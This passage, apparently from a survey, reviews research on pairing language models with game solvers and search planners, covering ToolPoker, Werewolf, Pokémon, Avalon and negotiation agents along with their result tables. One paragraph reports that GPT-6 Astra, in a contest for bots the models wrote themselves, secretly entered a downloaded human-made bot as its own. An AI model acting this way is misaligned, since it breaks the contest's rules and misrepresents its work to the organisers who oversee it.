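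The most detailed test of the idea is ToolPoker, a system from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It is built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters.

### Three flaws in unaided play

The team first had eight language models play two kinds of poker without help. Leduc Hold'em is a miniature game with six cards. Each player holds one card, and the dealer reveals one more between two betting rounds. Limit Texas Hold'em is the full game with fixed bet sizes. In each game the models faced three programs trained by reinforcement learning (NFSP, DQN and DMC) and a fourth based on CFR. In Leduc the fourth program used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. In Limit it used DeepCFR, which estimates regrets with a neural network instead of storing them in a table.

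No model beat the CFR program in either game. GPT-4o and o4-mini came closest in Leduc, losing 8 chips over 100 games, and Qwen2.5-72B came closest in Limit, losing 57.5. Averaged over the four opponents, all eight models lost at Limit, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, lost 205.8 chips per 100 games. A player who folded every hand would have lost at most 150, since the forced bets are one and two chips.

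Lin and colleagues found three recurring flaws in the models' written reasoning: the models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own conclusions. In one hand, GPT-4o held a king and a ten of different suits before any shared cards were dealt. It judged these cards too weak to continue profitably, although they win about 60% of the time. It then concluded that calling was best, but folded. In another hand, Qwen2.5-3B raised with a two of clubs and a ten of hearts, partly because a raise would "give you more information". It described these cards as a suited connector, a term for two neighbouring cards of the same suit.

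To measure the flaws, the team had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 explanations from each of five models on scales from 0 to 2. In Limit, the best model, o4-mini, scored 1.57 for principled reasoning, 1.65 for factual accuracy and 1.88 for acting consistently with its reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.55, 0.30 and 1.60. By this grading, contradictions between reasoning and action were the mildest of the three problems. The team checked the grader against 20 professional-style explanations, but GPT-5 had helped to produce those, so the scores may partly reflect how language models portray expert reasoning.

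All eight models are well behind current models, so the size of their losses is weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform.

### Training without the tool

Before adding a solver, the team tried to train the flaws away. The resulting model, BC-RIRL, serves as the no-tool control. CFR+ supplied the actions for about 5,000 poker situations, GPT-5-mini wrote an expert-style explanation for each, and Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate them. The model then played against a random opponent and received a reward for every action:

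reward(a) = [ R(a) − mean of R over all actions ] / standard deviation of R

R(a) is the regret that a CFR solver has accumulated for action a. The reward is positive if that regret is higher than the average for the alternatives. A poker hand pays out only at the end, but this reward gives the model feedback on each step.

Training reduced the average loss in Limit from 121.6 to 77.6 chips per 100 games. It improved the style of the explanations much more than their accuracy. In Leduc, the score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, close to the maximum, while factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The trained model had no solver, but it had learned to write as if it were quoting one. In one hand it wrote that the equilibrium "prescribes calling here with probability 1.0", when the legal actions were to fold, check or raise.

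### Adding the solver

In ToolPoker, the model writes out the state of the hand as a query, and a single interface returns the solver's action, the equities (each player's chance of winning) and the ranges (the hands each player might hold, with their probabilities). The model then finishes its reasoning and names an action. Lin and colleagues combined everything in one query because a model that has to call several tools per hand makes more mistakes, and each mistake carries over into the next step.

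Training again has two stages. For imitation, a script inserted tool calls and their results into the roughly 5,000 expert explanations. Reinforcement learning then used 400,000 game states, labelled with the action that a CFR solver had taken in each. The reward has three parts:

- +1 if the model's final action matches the solver's, and −1 if it doesn't
- up to 1 for laying out the reasoning, the tool call, the result and the answer in the required order
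- the fraction of tool calls that run successfully

The last two parts have adjustable weights. The table shows net chips over 100 games for the same 7B model in its three forms. The big blind in Limit is two chips, so halving the Limit figures gives bb/100.

| Game and opponent | Untrained | BC-RIRL (no tool) | ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, NFSP | −53.5 | −77.5 | +60.5 |
| Limit, DQN | −188.0 | −82.5 | +63.0 |
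| Limit, DMC | −144.0 | −80.5 | +61.5 |
| Limit, DeepCFR | −101.0 | −70.2 | −5.0 |
| **Limit, average** | −121.6 | −77.6 | +45.0 |
| Leduc, NFSP | −57.5 | −37.0 | +11.5 |
| Leduc, DQN | −93.0 | −64.5 | +18.0 |
| Leduc, DMC | −73.0 | −43.5 | +1.0 |
| Leduc, CFR+ | −68.5 | −34.0 | −3.0 |

### How much of this is the tool

A hundred games is very few for poker. The team dealt 50 hands and played each one from both seats, which cancels some of the luck, but reported no margins of error. If a typical hand of Limit moves ten chips, luck alone shifts a 100-game total by something like 100 chips, and an average over four matches by about 50. The improvement from −121.6 to +45.0 is hard to explain by luck, especially as ToolPoker did better than BC-RIRL in all eight matches. The results against the CFR programs are much less certain. A model could lose 5 chips to DeepCFR whether it plays exactly as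 well as DeepCFR or considerably worse.

BC-RIRL is an imperfect control too, because it had a different reward and different training games as well as no tool. The team got better evidence by removing one part of ToolPoker's reward at a time. Without the reward for matching the solver's action, the model could still call the solver and was still rewarded for doing so, but in Leduc it lost 58.5 chips to NFSP, 72.0 to DMC and 54.5 to CFR+, about as much as before any training. Removing either of the other two parts worsened its result by at most 2.5 chips in any match. So access to the solver barely helped until the model had been trained to follow its recommendations.

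This also means that ToolPoker doesn't really test the argument it is meant to support. The required format includes a tool call, so the model never has to decide whether a situation needs a solver. It only has to translate the hand into a query and copy out the answer, which ordinary code could do without error. Lin and colleagues report that the model sometimes sends the solver the wrong cards and sometimes ignores the action the solver returns. The sample of training data in their paper seems to contain both kinds of mistake. Each player has put in ten chips according to the reasoning but six according to the query, and the final answer is to call when calling isn't among the legal actions.

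A model that copies its solver perfectly is as exploitable as the solver, and every copying mistake loses chips. ToolPoker could earn more than its solver only by departing from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent, and its reward penalises every departure. Lin and colleagues don't report how the solver alone does against NFSP, DQN and DMC, so their results don't show how much the language model reduces the solver's winnings.

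The reward has a subtler problem with mixed strategies. Suppose the equilibrium bets a certain hand 60% of the time and checks it 40%. A model that always bets will match the solver's sampled action 60% of the time, while a model that mixes in the right proportions but draws its own action will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Predictable play therefore gets more reward than equilibrium play. This does no harm if the tool returns the same action that the reward checks, since the model can copy it, but a model that received only the frequencies would learn to be predictable. Matches against programs that don't adapt would not reveal this weakness. The team measured only chips, although exploitability would have revealed it and is easy to compute in a game as small as Leduc.

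### What the language model adds

If the solver picks the action, the most obvious thing left for the language model to do is explain it. This is useful because a solver outputs a table of frequencies without reasons. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, tried to put such tables into words. They fitted a decision tree to a commercial poker solver's strategy and used it to write short rules about why two similar hands should be played differently. With these rules, language models in eight configurations came much closer to the solver's frequencies on hands whose solution they hadn't seen. The average distance fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the models identified the solver's most frequent action 76.1% of the time instead of 57.2%. The rules evidently contain strategic information, but they don't replace the solver, because the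 program that writes each rule uses the solver's analysis of that hand.

Tools also helped GPT-5.4 write more accurate chess commentary. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that it made errors in 22.0% of its individual claims about chess positions without tools, and in 9.2% when it could use an engine and other chess tools. The study attributes the better verdicts on moves mainly to engine evidence, not to better chess judgement. A model must also stop calling tools in time to answer. Gemini, which had the lowest error rate without tools, used up its allowance of tool calls on 25 of 125 positions and wrote no commentary on them.

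A language model can add more where the goal isn't simply to win. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose six chess tasks that neither an engine nor a language model can do alone, including predicting the moves of human players at different levels, rating how interesting a puzzle is, and commenting on whole games. An engine can find the best move but can't tell which mistake a person short of time will make. The team trained two versions of the same language model to consult the engine Lc0. One received a text summary of the engine's top moves and their values. The other also received the engine's internal activations, which a small network converted into 32 vectors that the language model could process like words.

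The text-only version ended up following the engine on every task, and training did not improve its results on commentary or puzzle interest. The version with the activations learned to query hypothetical positions several moves ahead. Tool callers may therefore struggle partly because a few lines of text leave out most of what the engine has computed. But these tasks measure how well a model understands and imitates people, so they don't show that a language model can make an engine play better.

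Negotiation is a more promising case, because someone has to turn the conversation into numbers before a solver can use it. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a negotiating agent that computes its offers by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity within fixed limits. The offers are Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative would be better for one side without being worse for the other. That guarantee depends on how accurately the agent estimates what the other side wants.

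Calling a solver also requires that one exist for the game. ToolPoker has one because researchers spent decades on poker solvers, and *PokerSkill* (2026), whose agent plays without a solver, lists the reliance on solver access as a limitation. Lin and colleagues say that their design would work for other games with hidden information, such as mahjong. For each new game, someone would have to build a solver interface, translate the game's states into text, assemble expert explanations and repeat both stages of training. Their own extension was to three-player poker, where ToolPoker won 30.8 chips, GPT-4.1-mini won 5.9 and the untrained 7B model lost 36.7. This shows that the method can handle a third player against weak opposition, but it doesn't test the method outside poker.

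### Agents that choose or write their own tools

General agents might get around this limit because they can write and run code instead of depending on a tool that someone prepared for the game. In September 2026 Jacopo Attolini, who works in the AI industry, presented a bot that plays Balatro, a video game based on poker hands. The bot is built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and uses Python for its calculations. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*, it won several times with the Black Deck at Gold Stake, widely considered the hardest combination in the game. Attolini first said it won reliably, then conceded that this "might be a strong word".

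Balatro has no opponent, so there is no equilibrium to compute and nobody who could exploit a predictable style. The player builds a deck and tries to reach a target score in each round. The difficulty lies in chance and long-term planning, so a program that estimates expected scores is the right tool. The bot's success is evidence that a language model can combine its own judgement with numerical tools over a long game, but not that it can handle an adversary.

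In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had agents play chess, 5×5 Go and 6×6 Hex against opponents and let the agents choose their own tools. The agents worked in an isolated environment with no internet access, so they couldn't download an engine, but they could write Python programs and notes for the same model to use in later games. The model's weights stayed fixed. After each of 20 rounds, the model reviewed the games and revised its programs and notes. The team measured its progress in separate games that it couldn't review.

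In the harder chess setting, against a restricted version of the engine Stockfish, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from 37.5% of the points to 73.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from near zero to 36.9%. Only the programs and notes that the models had written and saved carried over from one round to the next, so lasting gains like these had to come from them.

Several other models barely improved at chess, and the less successful ones often didn't use a relevant program or note they had saved. Claude Opus 5 made good progress at Go until a faulty revision of its tools in the last round sharply lowered its score. Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment on NetHack, a long single-player dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the map. GPT-5.6 Sol's score there fell from about 570 to 420, although it had improved more per dollar than any other model across the board games. Chess,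 Go and Hex have short, exact rules and no hidden information, and textbooks describe how to write a search planner for them. NetHack is much harder to reduce to a small program. The experiment did not include a game that has both hidden information and an opponent, where an agent would need something like CFR and would have to know that ordinary search isn't safe.

An agent with internet access can also fetch an expert program that already exists. GPT-6 Astra did this in October 2026 at StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models get an hour to write a bot for the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that after the model's bots kept losing to a bot written by humans, it downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-made bots, and entered it in place of its own. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, removed the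 borrowed code, let the model continue, and said a few hours later that the model's own bot could now beat top-tier opponents.

Stardust is an expert bot, not an equilibrium solver, and we can't tell from a single incident, known mainly from social media posts, how often agents would do this. Still, the model recognised without prompting that its own play wasn't good enough and found a program that played better, which ToolPoker's training never required. It either didn't recognise or didn't respect that the contest was about bots the models had written themselves. No controlled experiment seems to have let an agent play poker, install a solver if it wanted to, and choose when to consult it.

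## The case for a language model that proposes and a solver that chooses

A solver can't search a conversation sentence by sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and although most are gibberish, far too many sensible ones remain. CFR needs a short list of actions at each information set, and a search planner needs a limited number of branches. The usual remedy is to have a language model propose a few options and a solver or search planner choose among them. DORA shortlisted its Diplomacy orders in much the same way. This arrangement makes sense because language models are good at suggesting sensible actions but poor at working out how an opponent could exploit those actions.

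### Turning a conversation into a game

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, applied this idea to whole dialogues. The team, at Google DeepMind, represents a conversation between two language models as a game tree:

1. Each player starts with private information, such as which fruit they own and how much they value each kind.
2. The player whose turn it is picks an instruction from a short list, for example to use a calm, assertive or submissive tone. These instructions are the actions of the game.
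3. The language model writes a message under that instruction. The same instruction can produce different messages, so the tree treats this step as a move by chance, like the deal in poker.
4. The other player sees the message but not the instruction behind it, and picks an instruction for the reply.
5. When the players reach a deal or run out of turns, a language model reads the conversation and gives each player a payoff.
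6. CFR computes an approximate equilibrium, which gives the probability of each instruction at each point in the conversation.

An information set here consists of the messages so far, the player's private information and the player's own earlier instructions. To play, the agent samples an instruction according to the equilibrium probabilities and adds it to the language model's prompt.

Every branch of the tree requires a call to a language model, so the method takes a lot of computation. With four instructions, one sampled message per instruction and four turns, the tree has 340 messages and 256 finished conversations to score. With three sampled messages per instruction, it has 22,620 messages and 20,736 finished conversations.

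### An example with two styles

Suppose two speakers debate whether pupils should wear uniforms, and each chooses beforehand to argue factually or emotionally. A language model writes many debates for each combination of styles, and a second model judges who won each one. The table shows how often the speaker in favour wins.

| | Opponent is factual | Opponent is emotional |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker in favour is factual** | 60% | 30% |
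| **Speaker in favour is emotional** | 40% | 70% |

A speaker in favour who is always factual will meet emotional opponents and win 30% of the time, while one who is always emotional will meet factual opponents and win 40%. Choosing each style half the time gives (60 + 40)/2 = 50% against a factual opponent and (30 + 70)/2 = 50% against an emotional one, so the opponent cannot lower the speaker's win rate by changing style. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is to be factual two thirds of the time, which holds the speaker to 50% with either style.

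The guarantee of 50% covers only the listed options. Suppose the opponent can also mock the speaker in favour, who then wins 20% of debates when factual and 40% when emotional. The half-and-half strategy wins only 30% against mockery. If the table had included mockery, the solver would have recommended being emotional every time, which guarantees 40%. A missing option can therefore change the recommended strategy as well as weaken the guarantee. The solver also can't recommend a better style for the speaker in favour if nobody listed it.

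Even within a listed style, the percentages describe only the speeches this model writes. A human opponent might make a much better factual case than any speech the model wrote to fill in the table.

### What the solver gained

Gemp and colleagues tested their method on debating, scheduling a meeting and trading fruit. Their baseline was the same language model given no particular instruction. "CFR gain" is what a player gains by switching from the baseline to the solver's strategy while the other player keeps to the baseline. NashConv measures how much the players could still gain by deviating when both follow the solver. It is normally the sum of the two players' gains, or twice the exploitability defined earlier. Both figures are averages over 200 randomly generated games. The table also shows how often a language model could identify the instruction that produced a message.

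| Domain | Options | Instruction recognised (chance level) | CFR gain | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Appeal to logic, authority or emotion | 47% (33%) | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | Day to propose | 26% (14%) | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | Tone | 43% (33%) | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The solver's strategy beat the baseline in all three domains, and players could gain little by deviating from it. A debate is worth 0 or 1 to each side, so the gain in that domain is roughly one extra win in ten. But both measures apply only inside the game that the language models created. No people took part, and the model that assigns the payoffs is sometimes wrong about who got what.

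Trading and scheduling can also benefit both sides, so even with a complete list of options, an equilibrium would not guarantee either player a particular result. In such games CFR leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind in which the players' choices may depend on each other. So although the team observed a low NashConv in these games, the algorithm does not guarantee it.

The language model often failed to follow the instructions. In the fruit trades, the recognition test identified only 17% of the "submissive" messages, which is below chance. Yet "submissive" was the most probable instruction in the first equilibrium the team computed for that domain. That instruction can still be the right choice for this model, because the payoffs come from the messages the model actually wrote, but the result isn't evidence that a submissive tone helps in negotiation.

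To find options missing from the list, the team used Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). This algorithm computes an equilibrium over the current instructions, asks the language model for new ones, tests them against that equilibrium and adds the most successful. It then repeats the process with the enlarged list. In the fruit trades, the list began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and PSRO added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The equilibrium moved away from "submissive" to a mixture of mainly "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". PSRO therefore reduces the problem of missing options, but it can only add instructions the language model proposes, and it stops after a few rounds.

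A real opponent will also write messages that aren't in the tree. To handle these, the team trained a small neural network on the solved games to predict the equilibrium probabilities from the text of a conversation. They then imagined two players who each choose either the model guided by this network or the baseline to negotiate for them. In equilibrium, players chose the guided model about 76% of the time for trading fruit but only 44% for scheduling meetings, so the solver's advice carried over to new games in the first domain but not the second.

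### Grouping messages into actions

A team can let the language model talk freely and sort its messages afterwards, instead of listing instructions in advance. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this for a party game about hidden identities. Two of the seven players are Werewolves, who know each other and secretly kill a player each night. The others form the Village. They include a Seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. Each day the survivors speak once in turn and then vote to eliminate someone. The Village wins by eliminating both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

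Players already choose kills and votes from short lists, so only the speeches need simplifying. The team had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, play 1,000 games against itself. At each turn to speak, the model wrote three strategically different speeches and used one at random. An embedding model converted every speech into 1,536 numbers, giving similar numbers to speeches with similar meanings. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorted the speeches into three groups for the Werewolves and two for each of the other roles. The team used DeepCFR, the neural-network version of CFR, to solve the game in which players choose a group instead of a sentence.

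The team then used the solver's regrets to rank the three candidate speeches at each turn, and fine-tuned the language model to prefer the better ones. They repeated the process with another 1,000 games played by the fine-tuned model, allowing one more group of speeches per role. In the first round, one of the Werewolves' three groups consisted of speeches in which they accidentally admitted to being Werewolves. By the third round that group had disappeared, and the model had learned to pose as the Seer and report invented findings.

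Over the three rounds, the agent's win rate against the final version of itself rose from 54% to 73% as the Werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the Village. Xu and colleagues also had other agents play against the final version:

| Agent | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as Village |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' agent | 73% | 27% |
| SLA (a trained policy picks among a fixed model's suggestions) | 69% | 25% |
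| Cicero-like agent (13 hand-written speech actions) | 66% | 21% |
| ReCon (prompting only) | 60% | 16% |
| ReAct (prompting only) | 58% | 16% |

Each figure comes from 100 games, so the lead over SLA could easily be luck. The test also favoured the new agent, because it had practised only against itself and its opponents were copies of itself. The advantage over the two prompted agents is more convincing, though nobody tested the agents against people.

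The groups are an abstraction, like the buckets of similar hands in poker, but much cruder. By the third round the Werewolves had five groups of speeches. "I am the Seer and player 3 is a Werewolf" probably falls in the same group as the same claim about player 5, though the two can lead to very different votes. K-means groups speeches by similarity in meaning, not by their effect on the game. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a perfect strategy for a limited set of speeches could still be easy to exploit with a speech outside the set. Adding groups and retraining the model addresses this as PSRO does, with the same limitation.

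### The consensus game

A solver can also use an equilibrium to choose among a language model's answers to a factual question, even though there is no opponent. Language models often contradict themselves. A model might name Chicago when asked where Barack Obama was born, but judge "Honolulu" correct when asked to check that answer. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns these two uses of the model into two players, a generator and a discriminator.

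Chance first picks "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator learns which. The generator then selects an answer from a fixed list of candidates. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses what chance picked. Both receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, so they do best by agreeing on which answers count as correct.

The generator and discriminator can agree on a wrong answer. If the generator offers "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect, and the discriminator interprets them that way, neither gains by deviating, so their shared error is a Nash equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues exclude it with piKL, the algorithm that kept Cicero's planning close to human play. Here it penalizes straying from the language model's original probabilities. After many rounds, the generator's policy follows the same formula as in Diplomacy, with the value Q of an answer equal to half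 the average probability that the discriminator calls it correct. The discriminator follows a corresponding rule.

Suppose the generator initially gives answer B three times the probability of answer A, while the discriminator accepts A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. The values of Q are then 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. With the penalty λ set to 0.1, as in the experiments, this difference multiplies the odds of A over B by e² ≈ 7.4, making A about two and a half times as likely as B. The discriminator also moves towards the generator, and the final ranking depends on which of them was more confident. The calculation takes about a fifth of a second per question, for 5,000 rounds of about 40 microseconds each.

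On ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult school science questions, this raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 51.9% to 61.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.3%, compared with 56.0% for the 65-billion-parameter model answering in the usual way. Most of the improvement didn't require an equilibrium. The 13B model reached 59.3% just by comparing how likely each answer was when the prompt asked for a correct answer and when it asked for an incorrect one. On grade-school mathematics, where the model wrote its own candidate answers, the method scored 23.0% and a majority vote scored 22.5%. On a test of helpful and honest answers, the method scored 61.1%, below the 69.2% of the 13B discriminator alone, though other values of λ raised it to as much as 70.6%.

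The method can't find a correct answer that isn't on the list, and if the generator and the discriminator make the same mistake, they will agree on a wrong answer.

### Search with a language model's moves, predictions and values

A search planner needs candidate moves, a forecast of the opponent's replies and a value for the positions where it stops looking ahead. *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) uses a language model to supply all three for Pokémon battles. Researchers have tried similar combinations in chess, but Pokémon adds hidden information and simultaneous moves. Each player has a team of six creatures, with one active at a time. On each turn, both players choose at once whether to attack or switch creatures, without knowing all of the other team's abilities.

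PokéChamp first has the language model suggest a few moves, and adds one or two from simpler programs. The language model then predicts what the opponent might do, and a simulator calculates the results, using statistics from past games to fill in what is hidden. After a few turns of this, the language model scores the positions reached. The planner picks the move with the best worst case:

move = argmax over a of min over b of E[ V(a, b) ]

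Here a is the player's move, b is the opponent's, and E[V(a, b)] is the expected value of the resulting position. A deeper search repeats this pattern for each further turn.

With GPT-4o as its language model, PokéChamp won 84% of games against Abyssal, the strongest rule-based program. PokéLLMon, an earlier agent that prompts GPT-4o without this search, won 40%. PokéChamp won 76% of its matches against PokéLLMon, and 64% when PokéChamp used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and PokéLLMon still used GPT-4o. Some of the advantage may come from accurate damage calculations rather than looking ahead. *Porimon* (2026), which builds on PokéLLMon, also did significantly better after its developers added calculated damage and more information about the game.

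PokéChamp then played against people online. It lost about a third of its games by running out of time and won 76% of the rest. Karten and colleagues estimate that without the losses on time, its Elo rating would be between 1300 and 1500, in the top 10% to 30% of players.

In the debate example, the formula's search for the best worst case would choose the emotional style every time, because its worst case is 40% and the factual style's is 30%, even though mixing the two guarantees 50%. PokéChamp considers only pure strategies like this one, because computing a mixture would take too long. Its worst case is also only the worst among the replies that the language model predicts. On recorded human games, the model's first guess at the opponent's move was right 13–16% of the time, and its first four guesses included the actual move 26–50% of the time. Some of the wrong guesses may have been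 as good as the move played, but a planner that overlooks the opponent's real reply can still overestimate how safe its own move is. In live demonstrations, people who knew they were facing PokéChamp noticed that it switched creatures too often and exploited the habit.

PokéChamp has to call the language model for each of these estimates, which is why it runs out of time. *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having the language model write the value function as a short Python program before play begins. MCTS then uses the program to choose moves. After a round of self-play, the system selects the positions where the program's estimate differed most from the search result or the final outcome. The language model proposes improvements based on these positions, one at a time, and the system uses a formula like the UCT score to choose which idea to try next. It then runs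 tournaments between versions of the program and builds on the successful ones.

The team tested Strategist on a bidding card game and on Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties similar to Werewolf. In Avalon, the search chooses the votes and other moves, and the language model writes the dialogue. Before it speaks, the model answers a list of questions, such as which players it suspects and how to cast doubt on them. It writes this list itself and improves it through self-play.

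Strategist won 38% of its Avalon games in a comparison with a system modelled on AlphaGo, which won 30%. In another comparison, Strategist won 44% and DeepRole, which combines CFR with a neural value function, won 33%. All of these systems learned from 160 games of self-play, a tiny fraction of the number Ataraxos used for Stratego. Light and colleagues found that the rival methods improved with more games. A language model's general knowledge is thus a good substitute for experience when experience is scarce, but that does not mean it leads to stronger play in the end.

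Ten people also played 30 six-player games of Avalon, with one person and five copies of Strategist in each game. The people won 36.7% of the time and Strategist 33.3%, with standard errors of 8.9 and 6.1 percentage points. The participants rated Strategist better than humans at concealing its role but worse at reasoning and cooperation. Its votes varied less by role than people's did, which made its role harder to guess.

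In a negotiation, a planner can simulate the conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had agents bargain repeatedly over the same kind of deal, for example between a seller whose costs are 43 and a buyer who can pay up to 63. At each turn, the language model proposes five strategies and writes a message for each. The system then simulates the rest of the conversation after each message, using another model, given the earlier negotiations, to play the opponent. It sends the message with the best simulated result.

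The team tried this method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, each in four roles. It gave the best average result of all the methods tested in 11 of the 12 cases, although its lead was often smaller than the margin of error. The team also asked each model to do everything, from listing strategies to simulating replies, in one long chain of thought. This did worse than the separate simulations in 11 of the 12 cases, which suggests that these models benefited from having a program organise the search.

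Liu and colleagues compute a best response to a predicted opponent rather than an equilibrium. They proved that no single policy is best against every opponent in their games, so an agent has to adapt to do as well as possible. They also proved that the loss from a faulty prediction grows only in proportion to the sum of the errors at each turn. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a competition agent with a similar need to adapt. A solver set the agent's offers and a language model wrote its messages, and the main difficulty was opponents who didn't behave as the solver assumed.

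### When the language model has the last word

The solver can also propose and leave the choice to the language model. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) computes an equilibrium policy in advance with a version of CFR that samples parts of the game tree. At each decision, the language model receives the equilibrium probabilities, an estimate of the opponent's playing style and considerations it may have overlooked in similar situations. It then chooses whether to follow the equilibrium. Unlike ToolPoker, SAGE is meant to depart from the equilibrium whenever that is profitable.

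The team tested SAGE on Leduc Hold'em and on small versions of Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, against six styles of opponent in each game. On average, SAGE earned more per game than the equilibrium policy alone: 1.14 against 0.91 in Leduc, 0.49 against 0.37 in Liar's Dice, and 2.74 against 1.08 in Goofspiel. This gain is expected from adapting to opponents with fixed habits, such as constant bluffing.

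An agent that departs from equilibrium also loses its protection against exploitation. In direct Leduc matches, a simpler agent that received only the equilibrium probabilities beat SAGE by 2.97 chips per game. However, these matches lasted only 60 games, and luck had a large effect. SAGE won 0.50 chips per game against the equilibrium policy itself, whose exploitability was below 0.01, so no strategy could win nearly that much from it in the long run.

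## The case for a language model that writes the game for a planner

PokéChamp and the negotiation planners call a language model repeatedly during play, which is slow, and every call can go wrong. The model can instead write a simulator of the game once, before play begins, as a program called a code world model. A search planner can then run that program thousands of times per move using little compute. Nicola Dainese and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 for single-agent environments. In October 2025, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended it to two-player games, including games with hidden information.

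They argue that a language model is better at translating rules into code than at choosing moves. When asked for a move, it relies on patterns from games in its training data, so it often suggests illegal moves, rarely looks far ahead, and does worse at unfamiliar games. Code can also be tested against recorded games, while there is no simple test for a good move. If the code simulates the game correctly, more computation improves play, because Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gets closer to the best move as it runs more simulations. However, the team ran all its matches at 1,000 simulations per move, so the results don't show how much extra computation would help.

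### Writing and testing the simulator

The agent starts with the written rules and recordings of five games between players who moved at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses these to write Python functions for whose turn it is (or whether the game is over), the legal actions, the effect of each action, what each player observes and the rewards. The functions contain no randomness, because dice rolls and card deals are actions of the chance player, as in a game tree. The code follows the format of OpenSpiel, a library of games and solving algorithms, so existing planners can use it directly.

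The first draft of the program usually contains mistakes, so the system turns each recorded move into unit tests that check whether the program reproduces the next position, the observations, the legal actions and the rewards. When a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

Lehrach and colleagues compared two ways of organising these repairs. In the first, the model always revises its latest version of the program, in one long conversation. The second is a tree search over programs, which keeps many versions and starts each repair from a fresh prompt containing one version and one failed test. The search favours versions that pass many tests but also selects those it has seldom tried to repair, so it can abandon a bad revision and return to an earlier one. Both methods worked for all five games without hidden information. With tree search, Connect Four took two calls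 to the model and backgammon about 17.

The model can also write a value function, but the recordings contain no correct values to test it against. The model therefore writes several, and the system picks the one that wins a tournament played inside the generated simulator. Value functions improved play in only two of the ten games. The team also used the simulators to train small neural networks that choose moves without searching. In the games without hidden information, these networks usually lost to the planner.

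### Guessing what is hidden

Information Set MCTS must sample a complete hidden state before each simulation, so the model must also write an inference function. This function takes everything a player has seen and done and returns a possible history of the game, including the deal. A test replays this history in the simulator and checks that it produces exactly what the player observed. In poker, for example, the function fails if it deals the opponent a card the player holds.

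In "open deck" training, the recordings reveal the hidden cards afterwards, so the tests can check every step of the simulator. In "closed deck" training, the recordings contain only what one player saw. The tests can then check only that replaying the guessed history in the simulator produces the right observations, and that random games run to the end without crashing. A simulator and an inference function could pass these tests even if they both implement the same wrong game. Lehrach and colleagues rely on the written rules and the required format to prevent this.

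Closed-deck training was harder. In a bargaining game, the inference function passed 67% of tests on new games, compared with 100% after open-deck training. The agent's average payoff against Gemini fell from 8.9 to 7.1, while Gemini's rose from 4.0 to 6.5.

Neither kind of training teaches the inference function how likely each possible history is, which can distort the estimated value of a move. In Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Suppose a player with the queen faces a one-chip bet from an opponent who always bets with a king and bets a third of the time with a jack. The opponent then holds the king 75% of the time. Calling wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip otherwise, so it breaks even on average. An inference function that deals the king and the jack equally often would make calling appear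 to gain one chip on average, yet it would pass every test, and so would one that always deals the jack. The recordings can't supply the right probabilities, because players who move at random bet as often with a jack as with a king.

### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

The agent played each game 100 times from each seat against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and recordings but chose its moves directly. Neither side received a list of legal moves, and an illegal move forfeited the game. The table shows the results after open-deck training, as wins, losses and draws for games that have them and as average payoffs for the rest.

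| Game | Hidden information | Newly invented | Agent's result | Games Gemini forfeited (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | No | 5 wins, 0 losses, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | No | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | No | No | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | No | Yes | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalized chess | No | Yes | 200 wins | 189 |
| Bargaining | Yes | No | 8.9 against 4.0 | 1 |
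| Leduc poker | Yes | No | +0.8 chips per game | 0 |
| Gin rummy | Yes | No | +122 points per game | 199 |
| Quadranto | Yes | Yes | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
| Hand of War | Yes | Yes | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |

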